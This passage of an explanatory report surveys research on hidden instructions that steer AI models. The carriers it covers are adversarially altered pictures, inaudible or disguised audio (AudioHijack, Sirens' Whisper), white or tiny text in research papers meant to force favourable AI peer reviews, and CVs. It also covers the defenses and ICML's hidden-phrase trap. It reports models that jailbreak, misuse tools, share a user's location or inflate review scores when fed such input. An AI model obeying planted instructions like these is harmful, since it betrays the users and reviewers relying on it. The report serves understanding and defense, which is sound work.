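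### Pictures that steer a model without words

A picture can also influence a model without containing any text. Scientific American describes research by Lukas Aichberger and colleagues in which small changes to an ordinary-looking picture made an agent respond as if it had received a command. The changes exploit the way a particular model processes pixels, so agents built on open models, which anyone can examine, are the most vulnerable.

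*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack with an attacker who controlled only one picture of about 300 × 300 pixels, such as an advertisement, on a trusted web page. Across 163 tasks and four open models, the agent proposed the attacker's chosen action in 95% to 98% of cases and also selected the right button or link for it in 70% to 97%. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, and the study did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude.

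Thirty people also compared MIRAGE screenshots with screenshots of five other attacks, including pop-ups and visible text. Each person made ten comparisons, choosing the screenshot that looked malicious. They chose MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons according to the published table, or 8 according to the accompanying text. By either count, MIRAGE was less noticeable than the alternatives. But nobody compared a MIRAGE page with an untouched one, so the study does not show whether people would notice MIRAGE on its own.

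### Size limits and previews

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. The firm says that if software has to change an image, the user should always see the version the model receives, even in command-line tools and APIs.

A size limit prevents the attack on Gemini CLI if no other program in the ingestion path resizes the picture. It also preserves small print that shrinking might erase. The drawback is that the picture uses more tokens, or that someone who uploads a very large photograph gets an error message. A model that processes a picture at full size may also receive tiny text that the user can read only by zooming in, because chat windows usually display large pictures at a reduced size.

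A preview of the shrunken image would expose text that appears after shrinking. Anthropic publishes its resizing rule and does not resize images that already fit its limits, so developers who use Claude can ensure that the user and the model receive the same image by shrinking it first, showing that copy to the user and then uploading it.

Even an exact preview does not help with faint text, because the text is just as faint in the preview. A product that uses OCR could also show the recognized words, which would be easy to read. Neither preview would reveal a MIRAGE picture, because the person and the model already receive the same pixels and the attack depends on how the model processes them.

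Previews also depend on someone looking at them, which is reasonable to expect when a person uploads one photograph. But a single request to Claude's API can include up to 600 images, and an agent may take screenshots for hours while nobody is watching. Trail of Bits itself considers limiting what an agent can do without confirmation a stronger defense than size limits or previews.

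## What can a recording tell a speech system that listeners do not hear?

The carpenter's customer might also receive a voice message about the bookcase and ask an assistant what it says. Software has to convert the sound before a language model can use it, as it does with documents and pictures. The converted version can include signals that listeners did not notice, and sometimes words that nobody spoke.

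### With or without a transcript

Speech products use two main designs. In the older one, a *transcriber* (or speech recognition system) turns the recording into text and passes it to a language model. In the newer one, a *direct audio model* takes in the sound as tokens or similar numerical codes and answers without first producing a transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move to direct audio models to the delay and loss of acoustic information in a chain of separate programs. A direct audio model can identify a piece of music or guess from background noise where someone made a recording, which a transcript of the words would not allow.

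The two designs leave different evidence of an attack. With a transcriber, the language model receives the transcript. If the product keeps the transcript, a person can compare it with the recording and find an extra sentence. The transcript alone does not show whether that sentence came from a hidden signal, a voice in the next room or a transcription error.

A direct audio model leaves no transcript, so investigators have only the recording, the answer and the log of any actions the model took. Asking the model for a transcript afterwards is little help, because the same model would produce it from the same altered sound. A separate transcriber might not respond to the hidden signal, and its text would not be what the model received.

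### Why hearing and machine perception differ

People hear sounds between about 20 and 20,000 hertz (vibrations per second), but microphones can respond to sounds outside that range. They also distort some very high sounds, and the distortion can leave a copy of the signal in the recording at the pitch of ordinary speech. The recording then contains a voice that people in the room did not hear.

A loud sound can also hide, or *mask*, a quieter one, and people ignore much of what they do hear. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dense electronic music, which masks added noise better than soft piano does.

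Speech systems learn from examples which patterns of sound correspond to which words, and a change that a listener would dismiss as faint noise can make them recognize a different sentence. The MIRAGE pictures relied on a similar sensitivity in models that process images.

### Early attacks on voice assistants

DolphinAttack, published in 2017, used the distortion in microphones to give voice assistants commands that people could not hear. It needed special ultrasonic equipment, but a later attack, NUIT, worked with ordinary speakers. According to the University of Texas at San Antonio, a video could carry the NUIT signal to the device playing it or to another device nearby.

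Other researchers worked with sounds that people can hear. *Did you hear that?* (2018) defines an *adversarial example* as a recording that sounds harmless to people but that a speech recognition model misinterprets. It contrasts this with an earlier attack, Hidden Voice Commands, whose garbled sounds could make a listener suspicious.

Early listening tests showed that people can notice something odd in a recording without understanding the command in it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), none of 22 listeners recognized any hidden speech. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), no listeners heard the target phrase either, but 32% to 56% heard something abnormal, depending on the recording.

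Listeners can sometimes notice changes described as "imperceptible." In a test for *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners heard the original and altered versions of a recording and chose the more natural one. They chose the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Listeners in the study also became better with practice at telling altered recordings from clean ones.

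### AudioHijack: altered files

These attacks made a transcriber produce a chosen command. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues described AudioHijack, which alters a recording to change how a direct audio model responds. The attacker controls only the recording, which might be a song or part of a meeting, and cannot predict what the user will ask about it.

The researchers tried to make 13 openly available models refuse a request, say they could not process the audio, state a falsehood, give the user a malicious link or adopt a strange persona. For three models that could use tools, they also tried to trigger web searches, downloads and emails. They tested each altered recording with 100 user requests that had not been used to make it.

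Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the behavior. The lowest rate was for a two-step action, reading the user's calendar and emailing the entries to someone else. One model, Voxtral-Mini, did this in only 59% of trials because it often asked for confirmation before sending the email. Another model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control, with success rates of 15% to 42%. The researchers think its small vocabulary of audio tokens left less room for fine adjustments.

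Like MIRAGE, AudioHijack needs an open model, because the attacker must know the target's architecture and parameters (the numbers that determine how it processes input). But some commercial services run models closely related to open ones. Chen and colleagues therefore took recordings that had worked on open models and sent them to three commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral, a French AI company.

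| Behavior | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying that it can process the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Using a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

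The attack was usually weakest on Voxtral Small, which shares its audio software with the open model but has a different language model. A newly made recording would probably succeed less often than these rates, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already succeeded elsewhere. They also supplied their own tool definitions, so the test shows that the models would request harmful actions but not that a finished product would carry them out. They did not test the closed audio models behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

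The evidence that people would not notice the alteration is weaker, because the study had no human listeners and based its claim of imperceptibility on software measures of audio quality. The altered speech averaged 3.16 on one standard scale, which runs up to about 4.5. The alteration resembles the echo of a room, and the researchers compared the altered recordings with versions of the originals with a natural echo added. The scores therefore do not show whether someone who knew the original would notice the echo.

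Every AudioHijack test used digital files. The attack succeeded less often when the altered passage was a small part of a long recording. On one model, the success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute clip, although altering a longer passage recovered much of the loss.

### Sirens' Whisper: sound through the air

An attacker who cannot alter a file may still be able to play a sound near the user's device. In *Sirens' Whisper*, presented at USENIX Security 2026, Ling, Hu and colleagues used an ordinary loudspeaker to play sound near the upper limit of hearing to an iPhone one meter away.

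The test case was *jailbreaking*, getting a model to answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. Alibaba's transcription service transcribed the iPhone's recording for three commercial text models, while two direct audio models received the recording itself. The table gives the best result for each model. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing the forbidden answers were.

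| Model | Input | Did not refuse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 94% | 0.925 |
| Grok-4 | Transcript | 78% | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 78% | 0.745 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Audio | 98% | 0.813 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Audio | 58% | 0.503 |

The attack was fairly robust to changes in the room. With Grok-4, its success rate fell only from 78% to 76% when the researchers moved the loudspeaker from one meter to four. It stayed at 72% or above with recorded background noise from offices, parks, restaurants and streets. Using a different phone lowered it to 68%.

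When the researchers sent two older kinds of jailbreak through the same inaudible channel, Grok-4 complied in at most 22% of cases. Those jailbreaks contain strings of characters that make little sense when spoken, so the transcriber garbled them.

Ling and colleagues also tested whether people could hear the signal. Thirty-two participants aged 21 to 63 listened to pairs of recordings, one with the signal and one with only background sound, then tried to match a third recording to one of the two. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the background, about what guessing would produce. This is much stronger evidence that people can't hear the signal than AudioHijack provides, though the study included no teenagers or children, who generally hear high sounds best.

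The study shows that a hidden sound can deliver a long spoken request, but not that it can take over a stranger's assistant. The researchers themselves recorded the sound, converted it and sent it to the models. A jailbreak alone also does not give an attacker access to the user's accounts. The researchers expect the same channel to work for other instructions but did not test any.

A Sirens' Whisper attack should also leave more evidence than AudioHijack does. The microphone turns the signal into ordinary speech, so someone who replays the recording may hear a command that nobody in the room heard. If the product uses a transcriber, the command is in the transcript too. But many voice products act on commands immediately, and a user may never see a transcript or replay the recording.

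### Instructions beneath the user's voice

A user is often speaking when someone else's sound reaches the microphone. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) studied this situation by testing ten kinds of hidden or disguised instructions on 11 models. (This is a different team from the one that tested Office files.) Some instructions were inaudible, some sounded like noise, and some were ordinary speech that the user was unlikely to understand, such as speech in a foreign language.

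Most of this evidence comes from a benchmark that used software to mix synthetic voices and gave the models simulated tools. On average, the attacks succeeded in 49% of trials. The rate was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.1%, and lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27%.

The smaller model, Flash-Lite, was not necessarily safer, because a low attack success rate can reflect poor ability. A model that often fails to follow its user's instructions will also fail to follow those of many attackers. Without an attack, Flash-Lite carried out the user's request correctly in only 42% of cases, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. With an attack, these figures fell to 10% and 41%.

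Liu and colleagues also played sounds through the air. At half a meter, the average success rate was 69% with the source directly in front of the device and 28% with it at a right angle. They then asked 20 volunteers from their laboratory to use a Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can operate other apps. The inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. When the attacks used foreign speech or dialects, volunteers often noticed a voice but did not understand it.

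In one demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location and texted the link to the attacker. The experiment with volunteers used a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker, so its results do not directly apply to an attacker who has only a phone. Sirens' Whisper is better evidence for attacks with ordinary equipment.

### What listeners notice

Attacks on transcribers have become more reliable and harder to notice, though many people still notice them. Xu and colleagues hid commands in music and report a 100% success rate, both with files sent to five commercial transcription services and with sound played to Gemini, Alexa and Doubao. In a study with 200 participants, *Hearing Without Noticing?* found that 55.6% took the music played through the air for harmless audio. Only about 10% detected speech in it, compared with over 43% for an earlier method.

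How people listen also affects how much of a hidden command they understand. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), participants tried to write down the hidden commands. Those listening through a loudspeaker got about 94% of the words wrong, compared with 72% for those using headphones. Only 13% of the loudspeaker group thought the recordings were normal, but the group recognized fewer than 4% of the commands.

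A user who hears odd noise in a song will probably assume the recording is poor, so an attacker may not need to make a hidden instruction inaudible. The same noise would be more suspicious in a quiet office or in a voice message from someone the user knows.

### Interference without a message

A hidden sound can do harm even if it contains no instruction or false claim. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added sound below the range of human hearing to recordings and tested six direct audio models. One model's accuracy at recognizing a speaker's emotion fell from 75% to 8%. Listeners who rated how audible the added sound was, on a scale from 1 to 7, gave the altered recordings an average of 1.33 and the clean ones 1.17.

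Ordinary noise was nearly as damaging, lowering the same model's accuracy to about 12%. But a user who hears noise can move or repeat the question, while a user who can't hear the interference has no reason to doubt the answer. The effect on general questions about recordings was much smaller, usually between 11 and 15 percentage points. These tests simulated the sound's arrival at the microphone, but Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, played noise through the air to models such as Qwen2-Audio and found that it could trigger chosen actions or make the answers much worse.

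### Text that nobody spoke

A transcriber can also output words that nobody said, even without an attacker. Most research on this concerns Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open transcriber. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found such words in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions. Roughly 38% of those cases included potentially harmful or misleading statements.

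Long pauses made invented text more likely. Such pauses are a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, so the errors do not affect all speakers equally, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out. The paper also warns that software that uses the transcript cannot tell an invented sentence from a real one. A language model given the transcript of the carpenter's message would treat a sentence invented during a pause as something the carpenter said.

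The problem is easiest to measure with clips that contain no speech, because the correct transcript is then empty. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Whisper this way in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognizing whispered speech, tested newer transcribers on noise.

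| Test | Transcriber | Clips that produced text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues, 2025 | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues, June 2026 | Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues, June 2026 | Whisper small | 72.6% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM*, August 2026 | Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM*, August 2026 | Seed-ASR | 25.2% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM*, August 2026 | Funasr-ASR | 29.3% |

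The rates depend heavily on the choice of clips, since the same version of Whisper has rates of 40.3% and 86.9%. The lower figures for newer transcribers therefore do not prove that they are better. None of these rates applies to ordinary conversation, for which Koenecke and colleagues' 1% is a closer guide. Much of the invented text in Barański and colleagues' test was also easy to recognize. It included repeated acknowledgments, phrases from subtitles and labels for applause.

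The errors can be at least partly fixed. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal calculations and reduced the error rate from 86.9% to 27.3% for the large version and from 72.6% to 14.1% for the small one, with little loss of accuracy on real speech. The system proposed in *Whisper-Aware LLM* produced text for 4.5% of the noise clips.

### Defenses for audio

Simple defenses did little against AudioHijack. A prompt that warned the model about injected instructions lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most behaviors. Asking the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless answers. Distorting the audio slightly and looking for a change in the model's output detected attacks barely better than chance.

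Inspecting the model's internal calculations worked much better. AudioHijack makes a model give more weight than usual to the recording and less to the user's request. A detector that looked for this pattern caught 93% of attacks, and 69% when the attacker knew about the detector. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses someone else's model through an API would have to rely on the vendor to run it.

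Removing inaudible frequencies from a recording is the audio version of showing a model only what people see. It does not stop sounds like those in Sirens' Whisper, because the microphone has already turned the inaudible signal into speech. Other software looks for leftover high-frequency sound as a sign of an attack, but two of the three recording devices that Ling and colleagues examined had filtered that sound out.

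Liu and colleagues' defense separates overlapping sounds, checks whether a second voice belongs to the same speaker, and blocks the input if that voice says something meaningful. It reduced the success rate of inaudible attacks modeled on DolphinAttack from 82% to 34%, and of foreign-language attacks from 72% to 29%. The false positive rate was 1.5% or less with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. The defense is therefore least suitable for meetings, where people often use assistants to take notes.

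When a product detects interference, it can also ask the user to repeat the question. Zhang and colleagues tested this against their low-frequency sound by giving the models both recordings. Average accuracy rose from 28.5% to 46.1%, but the second recording had no interference. The benefit could be much smaller if the interference continues while the user repeats the question.

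## What happened when hidden instructions were put in research papers and CVs?

In peer review, other researchers in the field read a paper and recommend whether a journal or conference should accept it. Machine-learning conferences struggle to find enough reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025. Some reviewers save time by giving the PDF to a chatbot, often against the rules. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a news article in *Nature* reporting that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review. (This Li is not the author of the Office study.) An author who suspects that a reviewer will use a chatbot has a motive to hide instructions in the paper, and unseen text survives most PDF extraction.

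### Seventeen preprints

The idea of hiding instructions for AI reviewers in papers was public before anyone reported its use. A blog post, *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces it to a social media message by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, in November 2024, and a paper by Rui Ye and colleagues that December. According to the post, Lorraine and Ye's group wanted to expose the possibility, not to cheat. But Lorraine's message, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, suggested that authors getting harsh reviews from AI consider hiding guidance for it.

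Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions, one to three sentences in white or tiny type, told AI tools to praise the paper or leave out its weaknesses.

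Nature then found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Its institution count is much higher than Nikkei's, partly because Nikkei counted only lead authors. Neither count measures how common the practice was, since a search for typical phrases misses instructions that are worded differently.

A KAIST professor who co-wrote one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and said the team would withdraw the paper from ICML, another large machine-learning conference. KAIST said it had not known about the practice and would draw up guidelines on AI. Gibney (2025) reported in *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* that some of the studies would also be removed from preprint servers.

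### Self-defense or bribery?

A Waseda professor defended the hidden text as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI." Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so in this view the text affects only people who are already breaking the rules. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, had some sympathy. Poisot had received a review with a chatbot's reply still in it, and said that a negative review from a chatbot lets an algorithm damage a researcher's career.

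The wording of the instructions undermines this defense. If authors only wanted to expose AI reviewers, they could have asked the model to include a telltale word or refuse the review. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin argued that the requests pointed to manipulation because they were consistently self-serving. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), an author who had hidden such an instruction admitted not having considered a neutral one. In hindsight the author would choose a neutral instruction, but noted that a reviewer who sees an obvious refusal can work around it.

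ICML rejected the self-defense argument in a July 2025 addition to its *Publication Ethics*. It said that hiding text in a paper to get a favorable review is scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use AI. It reasoned that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty even if the reviewer is forbidden to accept it. The same statement permits hidden text used to detect AI reviewers.

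The organizers had found a handful of cases among already accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's board but kept the papers, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. The rules later became stricter. For 2026, ICLR, a third large machine-learning conference, classed hidden instructions as research misconduct. ICML listed prompt injection among the abuses punishable by "cascading desk rejections", meaning rejections without full review that can extend beyond the offending paper.

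Publishers disagreed on whether reviewers could use AI. Nikkei Asia reported that Springer Nature allowed it in parts of the review process, while Elsevier banned it.

### Did the real instructions work?

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested five of the instructions from the preprints. They put each one into two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to review them. They used four review requests, written by researchers with reviewing experience, and repeated each test ten times. The hidden text had no measurable effect on the ratings.

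They then wrote their own instructions, which conflicted less with the reviewer's request, and tested them on 26 rejected papers. GPT-4o's average rating rose from 7.93 out of 10 to 9.79 with one version and 9.01 with another. On two of the papers, the reasoning model o3's rating rose from 6.40 to 9.39 and 8.22, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 7.23 to 7.78 and 8.19. They also hid text meant to stop the model from reviewing the paper. It worked every time on GPT-4o and in all 40 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, but in only 35% of attempts on Gemini.

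The hidden text in the 17 preprints may still have influenced some AI-written reviews. Collu and colleagues tested its actual wording on only one model, which already gave the two rejected papers about 8 out of 10 even without it. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested very similar wording on 12 models and found large effects on several, including a smaller version of GPT-4o. Nobody has shown that the text changed a real conference's decision, which would require knowing which reviewers had used AI and what they would have written otherwise.

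### A score that was already high

If a model rates nearly every paper highly, a positive review is weak evidence that hidden text worked. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, separated the effect of hidden text from this tendency. Ten models each reviewed three versions of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024: one unaltered, one with an added note that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and one with a note that did the opposite.

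The table shows the share of ratings that favored acceptance, including borderline ones, for the five models that always used the rating scale correctly. The share for the human reviewers was 43%.

| Model | No added text | Favorable text | Unfavorable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
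| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |

The human figure is 57 percentage points below 100%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, leniency accounts for 51 of those points and the favorable text for 6. For GPT-5-mini, leniency accounts for 11 and the text for 46. The models were lenient even though Keuper told them in the request that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of papers.

The favorable text produced only a small gain for Gemini because the rate was already 94% without it, so an average paper had little need for such text. The unfavorable text brought the rate down to zero, which shows that added text could control the verdict completely.

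Without added text, only two of the ten models favored acceptance more than 95% of the time, so Keuper overstates the results by writing in the summary that many did. Three others, versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, favored acceptance in only 6% to 14% of cases, and neither hidden note had much effect on them. More than half of their ratings were not on ICLR's scale, so they may have seemed to resist the notes only because they were bad at following any instructions.

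Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid requests for rejection, which avoided the problem of high starting scores. They tested one open model, Llama 3, on 484 papers that ICML had accepted, using the same request in four languages.

| Language of the hidden text | Average change in score (out of 10) | Papers with a harsher verdict |
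|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 20% |

A bias toward acceptance cannot explain such drops. The Arabic result is probably due to the model's weaker training in following Arabic instructions. Even with the Arabic instructions, the verdict changed for 37% of papers, and almost as many verdicts improved as worsened, so some changes in these experiments may be a reaction to any extra text. The model was small and old by 2025, and it received only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

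### Newer models

*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models. Eight open models reviewed 170 real ICLR submissions and 30 blank conference templates. Five commercial models reviewed 50 of these 200 documents.

The most effective strategy flipped the decision in 86% of cases on Mistral Small, an open model. Among the commercial models, the highest success rates for any strategy were 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The test used 50 papers, so 2% is one paper. Size did not predict resistance among the open models. Gemma 3 was highly vulnerable, while the similarly sized Qwen 3 resisted most of the strategies. Invented endorsements sometimes lowered the score.

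GPT-5-mini went from 54% to 100% in Keuper's test but did not change a single decision in Sahoo and colleagues' test. The placement of the text may explain the difference. Keuper put it directly before the paper in the user's message, where a model could easily take it for the user's own opinion, while Sahoo and colleagues hid it inside the document. If so, Keuper's figures overstate what an author can achieve with a PDF. Keuper also found that Gemini's web chat did not pick up white or tiny text from a PDF, while ChatGPT did.

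The most recent of these comparisons, by Li and colleagues, used 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. They hid one instruction in each PDF with a mismatched font, so that a human reader saw something harmless, such as a copyright notice. Among the papers that each model had originally rated below 8 out of 10, the hidden text raised the ratings of 76% with Gemini 3 Flash but only 9.5% with GPT-5.4. Some of the increases with GPT-5.4 may be ordinary variation between two runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant as GPT-5.4.

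These percentages leave out the papers that a model had already rated 8 or higher. The next table includes them for ICLR 2025 to show how much the hidden text added overall.

| Model | Rated 8 or higher without hidden text | Added by hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 15 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 3 points |
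| GPT-5-mini | 9% | 6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 0.4 points |

The Gemini models were therefore both the most lenient in this table and the easiest to sway on the few papers they did not already rate highly. Some of the high ratings were deserved, since ICLR had accepted about three-quarters of the papers in this sample. The results also depend on the conference. For NeurIPS 2022, Gemini 3 Flash rated 56% of papers 8 or higher without the hidden text, which raised that share by 29 percentage points.

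GPT-5.4 was slightly harsher than the human reviewers at ICLR, but most of the other models Li and colleagues tested were too generous, especially with weak papers. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that an author can also exploit a model without hiding anything, by revising only how the paper presents its work.

None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that OpenAI's newer models resist crude requests for praise. But Li and colleagues used a single instruction for most of their tests, and the effect on Gemini 3 Flash varied greatly with the instruction's wording.

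### Organizers set traps

In 2026, ICML used hidden text to enforce a ban on AI use by some of its reviewers. The organizers had offered two policies, one that banned AI and one that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers enforced the ban.

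They compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid text in the paper's PDF instructing any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use both by accident. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it.

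The organizers found that 506 people who had agreed not to use AI had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. They deleted those reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of the 506 were authors designated to review other people's work in return for submitting those papers. This presumably also penalized co-authors who had nothing to do with the reviews.

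Before the deadline, most leading models had followed the hidden text in over 80% of tests. The method probably catches a smaller share of actual AI use, so the 1% is a minimum. News of the trap was public for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer could remove the text, rewrite the answer or use a model that ignored it. Agarwal and colleagues say that the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone uploads the PDF and pastes the reply.

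Requests for two harmless phrases can succeed 80% of the time, even though some models rarely follow requests for praise, because the phrases don't conflict with the task of writing a review. Success also depends on the type of marker. When Collu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mention an irrelevant theorem, it did so in only 35% of reviews, and more often when the paper was theoretical. The method also relies on a weakness that vendors are trying to fix. Fixing it would stop authors from manipulating reviews with hidden text, but it would also deprive organizers of their trap.

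### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS adopted a similar method for its 2026 conference, and scientists objected publicly, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes. The conference lets reviewers use chatbots for background research but bans them from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents for reviewing, and the conversion made the hidden text visible in one paper. Auer assumed that the authors had tried to cheat and marked the paper for rejection, withdrawing the mark only after finding hidden text in a second paper and a discussion of it on Reddit.

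ICML put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, but that figure covers errors that affect reviewers, and this mistake could have harmed an author. Auer's first reaction was reasonable, since conferences had spent a year telling people that hidden instructions are misconduct. A blind reviewer whose screen reader reads out the stored text could make the same mistake. The NeurIPS committee says it tells reviewers who report the text not to penalize the paper, but this does not help if a reviewer lowers the score without reporting it.

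Organizers could reduce this risk by checking submissions for hidden text that authors had planted, then telling all reviewers that any hidden text they find came from the organizers. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a check before the editor adds a trap. But an announcement would also warn the reviewers whom the trap is meant to catch. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss its hidden text in detail for that reason, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate like ICML's.

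Auer objects more broadly that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same hidden text in all four papers assigned for review and in the conference's copy of Atito's own submission. Atito thinks the method puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

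Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted AI reviews. The trap's false positive rate is low and calculable, which is an advantage over software that guesses whether a text sounds like AI. The ICML version also applied only to people who had accepted a ban. But the trap detects only that a model handled the PDF. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

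### Hidden text in CVs

There is much less evidence about job applications. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls the preprints an obvious extension of the hidden instructions that applicants put in résumés to trick automated sorting. Khodayari and colleagues also found a few hidden recommendations of job candidates in their web search. Both show that people try this, but neither measured whether it got anyone an interview.

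The peer review results do not apply directly to CVs. A recruiter usually compares candidates for a limited number of places, so a model that rates every CV highly gives no candidate an advantage. Hidden text would have to move one CV ahead of the others. Whether it can depends on the model and on how the recruiter's software converts the file, and an applicant usually knows neither.

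## Can hidden content be found before the model reads it?

A recruiter who worries about hidden text in CVs can check the files before a model receives them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, did this for 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting software company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%. (This is a different team from the one that added low-frequency sound to recordings.)

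More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden lists of skills, work history or requirements copied from a job advertisement, but no hidden instruction. These lists can help a CV in an ordinary keyword search as well as with a language model. Some applicants were already hiding them in 2019. The records did not include hiring decisions, so the study does not show whether the hidden text helped applicants get hired.

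A detector that looks only for commands would miss most of this. The three main kinds of detector differ in the evidence they use.

| Detector | Evidence | What raises an alarm | Typical time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The extracted words | Wording that resembles an instruction to a model | About a second or less |
| Structure scanner | The file's own record of fonts, colors, positions and layers | A construct that can make the text differ from the page | Under 0.3 seconds |
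| Comparison tool | The extracted text and the rendered page | Words in the text that the page does not show | 20 to 70 seconds |

The times come from different studies and computers, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

### What plain text leaves out

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that converting a PDF to plain text keeps the words but can discard their positions, their fonts and how the page draws them. Those details would show that a reader could not see the text.

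Suppose the invented $200 deposit in the carpenter's invoice is in white type at the foot of the page. The PDF records the color, but the converted text does not, so the deposit looks like an ordinary line near the price and the delivery charge. A classifier that receives only this text cannot recover the color, however capable it is.

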